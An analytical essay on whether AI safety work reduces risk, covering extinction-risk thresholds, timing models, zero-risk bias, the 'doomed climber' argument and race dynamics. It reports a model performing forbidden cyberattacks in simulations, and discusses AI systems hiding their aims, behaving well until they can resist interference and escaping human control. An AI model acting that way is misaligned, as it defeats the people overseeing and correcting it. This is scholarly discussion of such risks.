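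Häggström does not demand zero risk because, he notes, even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give a number for his own limit, but thinks the current risk is far above it and well into double-digit percentages. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

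He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model from every company carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%. The limit has to cover all releases together, or each company can stay within it while the total risk keeps growing.

Consent is the hardest part of Häggström's argument. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not ask for the individual consent that doctors obtain from patients, because if every person could veto a risky project, hardly any large project would go ahead. A defender of AI could answer that a ban would also cause the deaths of people who never agreed to it, such as patients whom AI-designed medicines would have saved. That is a good reason to let voters weigh both sides, but it does not give a company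 the right to decide for them.

### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die anyway unless medicine improves enormously, and AI might prevent those deaths. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if medicine keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If δ is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40, which means δ can be as high as about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

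These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Waiting is often better than either, because safety work can reduce the risk in the meantime. The table shows how long *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting, depending on the initial risk and the share of it that safety work removes each year.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
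|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The rule behind the table is to keep waiting as long as another year removes more risk than it adds. If the risk from launching is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about two percentage points. But with 40 years of life left on average, each person in the model has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else that year, and 80% of those who die would have survived the launch. Waiting therefore also adds two points of risk, so waiting much longer gains nothing.

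The rule overstates the harm of short waits. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His model uses 2.5%, more than three times as much. At the real death rate, a year's wait in the example would lose about 0.6 points and still remove two points of risk. Waiting well beyond eight months would make sense, at least until the people now alive had aged enough for their death rate to rise.

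The bigger limitation is that the analysis excludes future generations. Bostrom leaves them for later work and says that other factors matter to an overall decision. Someone who gives future generations much weight would compare a few years' delay with the loss of everyone who might ever live, and would wait far longer.

When Bostrom lets the speed of safety progress vary, he usually recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full use. He expects progress to be fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, because researchers can then study that system directly instead of guessing from weaker ones. In his scenarios with a 20% risk, the best pause ranges from zero to about 16 months. He also recommends basing the end of the pause on test results rather than on a date fixed in advance.

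A pause to improve safety can do more harm than good if growth is AI's only benefit. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model to a six-month pause before launching AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Houlden assumes that the pause cuts the yearly risk by a relative 5% or 10%. In most cases, this did not make up for the delayed growth. The pause helped only when extra consumption kept most of its value and either the future counted heavily or the pause achieved the larger cut. Its effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%.

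Häggström has since attacked Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He made the same complaint about an earlier paper by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026 Amodei publicly supported slowing down.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must also improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control could seize the internet, possibly within six months.

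Amodei recognizes that delaying AI could do harm. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if others do not build the technology, authoritarian governments will control it. He therefore wants slower progress rather than none, and he says the extra time is worthwhile only if people use it wisely.

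Both men want more time for safety work, but Bostrom wants most of it after the most capable systems exist, and Amodei wants most of it before. Bostrom's plan is better if researchers learn most from the finished system and can keep it contained while they study it. Amodei's is better if systems become dangerous during development. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* gives one reason to worry about this, which is that AI that designs its own successors could make it easier for humans to lose control. If that happened during development, there would be no safe time to begin Bostrom's pause. Amodei's warning about the next six months, if correct, is strong evidence for slowing down before the most capable systems exist.

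### How people misjudge partial protection

Even someone with the right baseline may undervalue partial safety, because people strongly prefer removing a risk to reducing it. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they were undecided about insuring some property. They then offered a policy at half the usual premium. If damage occurred on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and the insurer would cover the loss. If it occurred on an even day, the insurer would refund the premium and pay nothing towards the loss. Eighty per cent of the students turned the policy down.

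Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person who is undecided about full insurance should prefer a policy that offers half the protection for half the premium. The first half of a premium hurts slightly less than the second, because money matters more to people as they have less of it. Yet people disliked the half policy. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky found an even stronger reaction in *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), where people wanted the premium to fall by more than 20% to make up for a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay.

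Kahneman and Tversky noted that many ordinary precautions are a kind of probabilistic insurance. A burglar alarm, new tyres and giving up smoking all make a loss less likely without ruling it out. Safety work on AI does the same, so people who judge it by instinct are likely to undervalue it.

Another of their examples is a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber revolver. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both reduce the chance of death by one-sixth. A player with no use for money after death should, if anything, pay more to go from four to three, because there is still a 50% chance of dying and never missing the money. A player who removes the only bullet is certain to survive and miss it.

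Someone who thinks the risk from AI is very high may undervalue a partial reduction. Cutting the risk from 67% to 50% saves as many lives in expectation as cutting it from 17% to zero, even though the first feels like failure and the second like a triumph.

Psychologists call the preference for complete elimination zero-risk bias. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, described two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the clean-up plans each prevented six cases a year across both sites. A third prevented five but eliminated all the cases at the smaller site. The third plan was the worst for public health, yet 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others. Some lawmakers have shown the same preference by writing zero-risk standards into law.

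Wording alone can produce the effect. In *Response Mode, Framing, and Information-Processing Effects in Risk Assessment*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1982) described a disease that would strike 20% of the population. When they presented a vaccine as protecting half the people who took it, 40% of respondents said they would get vaccinated. Other respondents read that two equally common strains caused the disease, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other. In this second group, 57% said they would get vaccinated, although the benefit was the same.

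An AI company could take advantage of this by advertising complete protection against one kind of attack, even if a rival's broader but imperfect defence prevented more harm. Buyers and regulators should ask how much a product reduces the total risk, including the risks it does not address.

### When the last step is worth extra

Eliminating a risk can be worth more than the last few cases it prevents. The campaign that ended smallpox cost about $300 million from 1967, and the World Health Organization estimates that it saves the world more than $1 billion a year. A programme that cut cases by only 99% would have prevented nearly as much illness at first, but countries would have had to keep vaccinating everyone, and the virus could have spread again wherever they became careless. After the last natural case in 1977, countries could stop vaccinating, which also ended the injuries and deaths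 the vaccine caused.

The same reasoning might justify some people's preference for cleaning one waste site completely. If a clean site no longer needs fences, inspectors or medical checks, preventing five cases there could be better overall than preventing six while both sites stay dangerous. But the survey question mentioned no such savings, so savings could not justify the choice there.

Removing the last part of a constant yearly risk can also make long-run survival possible. For an AI system, the last step would have extra value if it let people permanently stop monitoring the system. A developer who claims this extra value should name the precautions that could safely end. Some precautions had to continue even after smallpox was eradicated, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus and have to guard it.

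## The argument that delaying an inevitable failure makes it worse

In the comparison of a company's four options, a catastrophe did 100 units of harm whichever option the company chose. That may be too simple. If safety work keeps a system running longer while its developers make it more powerful, the eventual failure could do far more harm than an early one.

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn this worry into an argument against safety work. They start from the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence and conclude that, under certain assumptions, safety measures add to the danger. They present this as a puzzle. The conclusion seems highly implausible, but anyone who rejects it should be able to name the false premise.

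### The doomed climber

A rock climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher before she falls. She would break a few bones falling from four feet but would die falling from much higher, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

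1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

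The comparison premise implies that safety measures raise the power we expect AI to have when it first fails. The getting worse premise implies that we should then expect a worse world, so by common decency we shouldn't provide the measures. The certain failure premise rules out the objection that safety measures might prevent the failure altogether.

These premises are about expectations, so the argument can hold despite a lot of uncertainty, as long as high falls are worse on average. A particular high fall could do less damage than a low one, because there might be pillows or spikes under the climber.

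The comparison premise is plausible for AI because developers tend to keep making systems more powerful until something stops them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that researchers will do this as long as a system stays safe.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance. A clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time, so the "getting worse" and "comparison" premises don't apply. Aircraft are a harder case, because checklists may have helped make larger planes possible, and a larger plane kills more people when it crashes. They answer that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. They would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people, and they leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety.

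The aircraft example shows a limitation of judging safety measures by the first failure. Nobody judges airline safety by how bad the next crash will be. The total number of deaths over many years matters more, and it has to be weighed against the value of flying. The first failure deserves special attention only if it could be too severe to recover from.

### Whether failure is certain

An optimist rejects the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues say the optimist has to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because if disasters only become rarer, the next one comes later and does more damage. They give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve that fast.

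The first is that safety measures have to pass through fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the rules, program the safeguards or operate the off switch. This probably limits how reliable safety can become. But limited reliability makes failure certain only if exposure to the risk never ends, and even then the failure could be thousands of years away.

They also describe a "perfection barrier". Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and smaller targets are harder still. Very good safety needs similar precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. This seems right for a system already operating in the world, but it is less convincing for crude measures that need little precision, such as never connecting a system to a weapons network.

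Even if AI helps with safety, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate. Safety measures may usually be stronger than the dangers they guard against, but if both keep growing stronger, falling behind even briefly is enough for a disaster, and the later this happens, the worse the disaster will be. How likely such a lapse is depends on how far ahead the safety measures are. If their lead grows faster than the fluctuations, lapses become rarer, and the chance that one ever happens can stay well below 100%.

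These are good reasons to expect serious risk, but they do not establish certainty. *AI Survival Stories*, which shares two authors with the climber paper, estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity by multiplying the chances that four protections fail:

- AI progress stalls for technical reasons.
- Humanity bans dangerous research.
- Powerful systems turn out not to want to destroy us.
- People detect and disable the systems that do.

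If each of four protections has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%, but it rises to about 66% if each protection has only a 10% chance of working.

Even the second figure is far from certainty. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) denies that *AI Survival Stories* gives adequate grounds for expecting destructive conflict between powerful AI and humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in their published responses that they never meant their challenges to alignment as proof that it will fail.

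The argument works only if the failure is both certain and final. If a failure means an accident that kills 10,000 people, it may well be close to certain over a long enough period, but humanity would survive it and could go on to build something more dangerous. Extinction would be final, but nobody has shown that it is certain.

### Looking beyond the first failure

Cappelen and colleagues use the name "holism" for replies on which safety measures do make the first failure worse but should be judged by everything that happens, including later failures and the benefits along the way.

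One such reply is that people learn from failure. A climber who breaks her ankle may change her approach, whereas a harmless slip might teach her nothing. Safety measures make the first failure more likely to be serious, so it could teach people more. The three philosophers respond that if safety measures make each climb worse, they also make a series of climbs worse. That follows only if the climbs don't affect one another, but people who learn from a failure change what they do next.

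Another reply is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative because a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

They give more weight to a reply about disasters that nobody can prevent. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. But total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save the village.

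They describe holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but that premise is true in this example, because saving the village makes the first attack bigger. The example instead refutes the getting-worse premise, since fewer people die overall even though the first attack is bigger. AI may be similar. If a small failure would not stop a later large one, preventing the small one saves lives and has no downside.

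Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI is different because nobody can be sure that a final catastrophe will happen. A superintelligence might ignore humans, as humans mostly ignore ants. This answer is reasonable, but it makes their premise that failure is certain harder to defend if failure means the final catastrophe. They add that preventing small accidents could make the catastrophe happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts money and so develops faster.

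This last point is hard to reconcile with the climber analogy, because it treats an earlier catastrophe as worse. If a catastrophe will kill everyone whenever it happens, delaying it by ten years gives eight billion people up to ten more years of life. *AI Survival Stories* agrees in a footnote that if doom is certain, we should want it later. The climber paper avoids this conclusion by suggesting that the harm may have no maximum, because an even more powerful AI could enslave and torture people forever. Delaying extinction is therefore bad only if it makes a fate worse than extinction sufficiently more likely.

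### Limiting the damage

A safety net could still help a climber who is bound to fall. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "mitigation" and accept ordinary versions of it. For example, they agree that if an AI system is going to infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow, people should certainly develop an antiviral today.

They doubt that mitigation would do much against a final catastrophe, because the same fallible people and devices would have to carry it out. Repairing damage is also often harder than causing it, and deaths cannot be reversed. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling it takes extremely fine control.

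Mitigation may also change when a system fails. Suppose the harm equals the square of the system's power. A system that is certain to fail at power 5 does 25 units of harm. If a measure makes it equally likely to fail at power 1 or power 9, its average power at failure is still 5, but the average harm is (1 + 81)/2, or 41. Cappelen and colleagues therefore want mitigation that neither postpones failures on average nor spreads them out over time.

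That requirement is too strict because it leaves out how much damage the measure prevents. If the measure also halved the harm from any failure, the average would be 20.5, which is better than 25 despite the spread.

They concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea. Handles make a fall less likely, and a falling climber can grab them to slow herself down. She would climb higher with them, but the expected damage could still be lower. Some AI safety measures may work in the same way. Strict limits on what an agent can access, for instance, might prevent some failures and contain others.

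### The break-even condition

When failure is not certain, a safety measure can make failure less likely but more harmful if it happens. Suppose that a system is certain to fail without safety measures, and that its failure will do 10 units of harm. The table gives the expected loss with different measures.

| Safety measure | Lifetime chance of failure | Harm if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
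| None | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Postpones failure | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| Makes failure less likely, but later | 60% | 15 | 9 |
| The same, but the system grows faster | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Limits the damage | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Makes failure less likely and limits the damage | 60% | 9 | 5.4 |

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the lifetime chance of failure without the measure and h<sub>0</sub> the harm if the system fails. Let p<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> be the same quantities with the measure. Leaving aside the measure's cost, it reduces the expected loss if

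p<sub>1</sub> × h<sub>1</sub> < p<sub>0</sub> × h<sub>0</sub>

or equivalently

h<sub>1</sub>/h<sub>0</sub> < p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>

A measure that makes failure less likely but more harmful is worthwhile as long as the harm grows by a smaller factor than the chance of failure shrinks. If failure would originally cause 10 units of harm, cutting its chance from 100% to 60% is worthwhile as long as the harm stays below about 16.7 units. If failure is certain with or without the measure, any increase in harm makes the measure a mistake, as in the climber example.

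If safety work reduces the chance of failure only slightly, a small increase in the harm from a failure can outweigh the benefit. When the chance falls from 100% to 90%, expected harm rises if a failure becomes more than about 11% worse. When the chance halves, whether from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%, expected harm rises only if a failure becomes more than twice as bad. In the company example, safety work halved the risk, so if it also more than doubled the harm, the company would do better to build the system without the safety work, and better still not to build it.

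With AI, the harm could grow by much more than that. A failure that kills everyone is 800,000 times as deadly as one that kills 10,000 people. If safety measures replaced a certain failure of the smaller kind with a 1% chance of the larger, expected deaths would rise from 10,000 to 80 million. This is the most worrying version of the argument, and it applies even if the large failure is unlikely. But it assumes that nobody would cause the large failure after the small one.

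### Which safety measures the argument applies to

The argument is strongest against measures that only postpone failure while the system keeps getting more capable. For example, a filter might block every cyberattack that today's model can attempt, but fail against a later model. If the developer gives the later model control of important systems because the filter has worked so far, the failure would do more harm than an earlier one would have.

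Postponement is much less of a problem if the system stops getting stronger. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the paper overlooks the main safety proposal of people like Yudkowsky, which is to pause or halt development. If the climber can be persuaded to come down, nobody has to choose between giving her chalk and refusing it. Postponement is still a problem if people later abandon the pause, because development could then resume faster than before, especially if computer chips and research methods have improved in the meantime.

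Another commenter, who works on alignment methods, accepted that the argument applied to them because developers would probably use those methods to build stronger systems. But the commenter noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. If developers will make the system just as powerful with or without a safety measure, withholding the measure does not make the eventual failure less severe.

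Measures that lower the lifetime chance of failure have to meet the break-even condition, and developers should estimate both sides of it. A laboratory that reports only a lower failure rate has estimated p<sub>1</sub> but not h<sub>1</sub>. It should also report how much the safety work will increase the system's power and access.

The argument rarely counts against measures that limit the damage from a failure, because they reduce the harm directly. Backups that an AI system can't reach and stocks of antivirals are useful whether the failure comes early or late. Such measures could still do harm if they encouraged developers to build much more powerful systems.

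### Whether to allow small failures

If a small early failure could prevent a larger one later, it might seem better to let the small one happen. *AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which preventing an accident backfires. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system that could have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

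To see when the small failure would have been better, suppose that without safety measures it kills 10,000 people. With probability q, the shock leads people to prevent the later failure that would kill all eight billion. Otherwise the later failure happens. Safety measures prevent the small failure and have a probability w of preventing the large one. Expected deaths are then:

- without safety measures, 10,000 + (1 − q) × 8 billion
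- with safety measures, (1 − w) × 8 billion

The 10,000 deaths hardly affect this comparison, so the small failure leads to fewer expected deaths whenever q is even slightly larger than w. If safety measures have a 40% chance of preventing extinction, the accident would need more than a 40% chance of preventing it to lead to fewer expected deaths.

Judging by history, accidents rarely have such a decisive effect. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island, which made reactors harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments haven't banned cars or the things that pollute. Even when California banned Waymo from freeways, the company's cars kept running on city streets.

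An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and the developer could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are more common but less likely to lead to a ban, because a company can usually fix the immediate fault and carry on. People can also get used to warnings. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers found damaged seals after several shuttle flights, but NASA kept flying.

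Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that anyone is justified in greatly increasing the risk of serious accidents to get a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also point out that preventing minor accidents can teach people how to prevent major ones. And there may be no useful warnings, because a dangerous system could behave well until it is powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering. In that case, people who held back safety measures would accept extra accidents from weaker systems and learn nothing about the dangerous one.

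Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents. They propose "accident leveraging", which means being ready to push for a ban when an accident happens. They also deny that this means allowing accidents in the morally important sense, which typically applies to someone who has a duty to help and knows they could have prevented the harm.

Their policy advice makes that defence harder to accept. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer a policy that makes companies pay after accidents over one that requires a licence beforehand, and notes that making companies pay afterwards is less likely to prevent accidents. A government has a duty to protect its citizens. If it rejected licensing because licensing would prevent too many accidents, it would be allowing accidents in exactly the sense they describe.

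People can learn from many failures without letting anyone die. AISI found GPT-6 Astra carrying out forbidden cyberattacks in simulations, and *AI Survival Stories* accepts that near-accidents might be enough to cause a ban. In its story about 2030, the safety technology saves the city, but people could still have treated the attempted attack as a reason to stop. A developer who blocks such an attack should tell regulators and the public what the system tried to do, and should not make the system more powerful until they understand why.

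## Checking whether people's reactions cancel the gain

A safety measure can fail because of how people respond to it. Drivers may go faster, a company may release a product it would have held back, and a rival may hurry to keep up.

Suppose people use a system n times a year, and each use carries a small risk r of a serious accident. They should expect n × r accidents a year. If a safety measure cuts the risk per use by a fraction a, and use grows by a factor k, the expected number becomes kn × (1 − a)r. The measure has therefore multiplied the total risk by

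(1 − a)k

and it backfires if k is greater than 1/(1 − a). Halving the risk per use backfires once use more than doubles. A 10% cut backfires once use grows by more than about 11%, while a 99% cut leaves room for use to grow a hundredfold. Small improvements are the easiest to cancel. Careless use counts as well. If people use the system as often as before but take chances that double the risk each time, k is 2.

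A higher total risk can be worth accepting if the extra use is valuable enough. Suppose each use brings a benefit of $1 and an expected harm of 40 cents, and a measure halves the harm to 20 cents. If use then triples from one million to three million, the expected harm rises from $400,000 to $600,000, but the net benefit rises from $600,000 to $2.4 million. This argument is weaker when the users get the benefit and other people suffer the harm, and it fails if the harm is too large for any benefit to justify.

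### Cars and bicycle helmets

The best-known claim of a complete offset comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which examined the safety devices that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers' reactions and other offsetting effects had cancelled virtually all of that gain. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but had also led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, though his comparison between states did not show this pattern.

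The formula implies that the devices alone would have cut deaths by about a sixth, so driving had to become only 20% more dangerous to cancel the gain. The benefit of a seat belt is harder to cancel. If a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%, as NHTSA estimates, belted drivers would need to have about 82% more potentially fatal crashes to lose the whole benefit.

A later study of seat belts found no significant evidence that they made people drive more carelessly. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as belt use rose. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated.

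In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering followed individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips.

Most evidence suggests that cyclists don't offset the protection of a helmet by taking more risks. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no link between wearing a helmet and riskier behaviour, three found one, and two had mixed results. In ten of the 18, people with helmets cycled more safely. That may be because cautious people are more likely to wear helmets, so these studies cannot rule out a small offset.

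James Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) helps explain why the results differ. He argues that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to do so. A driver may forget about a seat belt within minutes, whereas an AI company knows what its safety team has achieved, profits from wider use and decides when to release the product. If Hedlund is right, AI companies probably compensate more than drivers do.

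### When safety work gets a system released

Safety work often makes AI more useful, because customers want a system that does what they ask. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

Suppose a company will release a system only if it estimates the chance of catastrophe at 2% or less. The current version carries a 5% risk, so the company keeps it switched off and the public faces no risk from it. Safety work then cuts the risk to 2%, and the company releases the system. The system is safer than before, but the risk to the public has risen from zero to 2%.

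The company's risk limit is probably too high, because the company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Its estimate of the risk may also be too low. If the worst failures stay hidden until a system is very capable, fixing the visible ones removes the main commercial reason for holding the system back and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged.

Tamlyn Hunt, who writes on philosophy and neuroscience, makes an extreme version of this argument in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He expects every safety method to leave gaps and a superintelligence to exploit even the smallest. Efforts to make AI safer would then amount to "enabling irresponsible development of ever-more-powerful AI", because they encourage people to believe that someone will find a solution in time. He wants a global pause on the most advanced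 models.

Hunt put his view to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, who replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are good enough. Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that every solution will be probabilistic, but thought safety work might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

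Whether that chance is worth having depends on how safety work affects the decision to build. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone will build a superintelligence, and a 99% chance that it will then kill everyone. The total risk is 89.1%. If safety work lowers the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone to 98% but raises the chance that someone builds one to 91%, the total risk rises slightly, to 89.2%. For someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, safety work does harm if it makes building even one percentage point more likely.

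If someone expects safety work to halve a 20% risk, the chance of building would have to double to cancel the gain, which is impossible if that chance is already above 50%. Hunt's argument is therefore strongest for people who think that safety work achieves very little and that developers might still be persuaded to stop.

The gain also depends on who would have done the work otherwise. Companies already have a commercial reason to stop their models from insulting customers or deleting files. A donor who pays for the same research may add little to safety, and may free the company's money for making its models more powerful. Companies are less likely to research how a much more capable system might hide its aims on their own initiative, because that work has less commercial value today.

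### How a race uses up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (disaster is certain) to 1 (disaster is impossible). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

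Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead in ability by 0.3.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.3.
2. Overtaking is then worth about s − 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
3. The rival therefore overtakes if s × e is more than 0.3.
4. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3/e.

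When enmity, e, is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. When e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance is 40%. When e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams, more enmity and more information can each increase the danger. For example, two teams that know they are level have no lead to give up for safety.

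In a small extension of the model, a race cancels a safety improvement only where the teams can still gain by giving up precautions. Suppose researchers give both teams a technique that adds 0.2 to their safety without slowing them down. With e at 0.5, a leader who keeps all the extra safety will lose, because the rival now has more to gain by overtaking. The leader has to cut its own precautions from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%. With e at 1, the leader's precautions are already so low that the rival could not overtake even by dropping all its own. The leader keeps the extra safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 50%.

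*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar conclusion about rival states and shows that a safety improvement can even make things worse. In the paper's model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

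In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, neither state uses it until someone has fully mastered the technology.
- Between about 17% and 20%, they use it if the state that is behind catches up.
- Below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race.

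If engineers cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%, both states start taking a gamble they had been avoiding, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Once the states are using the powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are willing to use the powerful version despite the danger.

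Stafford and colleagues point to autonomous weapons as a possible case where people's reactions cancel a safety gain. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability could persuade governments to use these weapons while a serious risk remains. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

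### How people behave in a race

These models assume that competitors calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, using data from 338 participants who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

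The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but they were not. A player's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict unsafe choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did take more risks.

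The extra risk-taking in the 10% group cancelled less than 2% of the reduction in setback risk. A winner who made unsafe choices at the average rate faced a setback risk of about 51% in the 90% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If players in the 10% group had been as careful as those in the 90% group, the risk would have been 5.6%.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, in an analysis that accounted for the players' previous moves and positions. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect depended on what the players had just done and was not statistically clear in every version of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance. Their players also risked only their own money, whereas an AI company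 puts everyone at risk and so has less reason to be cautious.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the reactions of three competing AI laboratories would offset a safety gain. Arriving early improves each laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and each considers only a third of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

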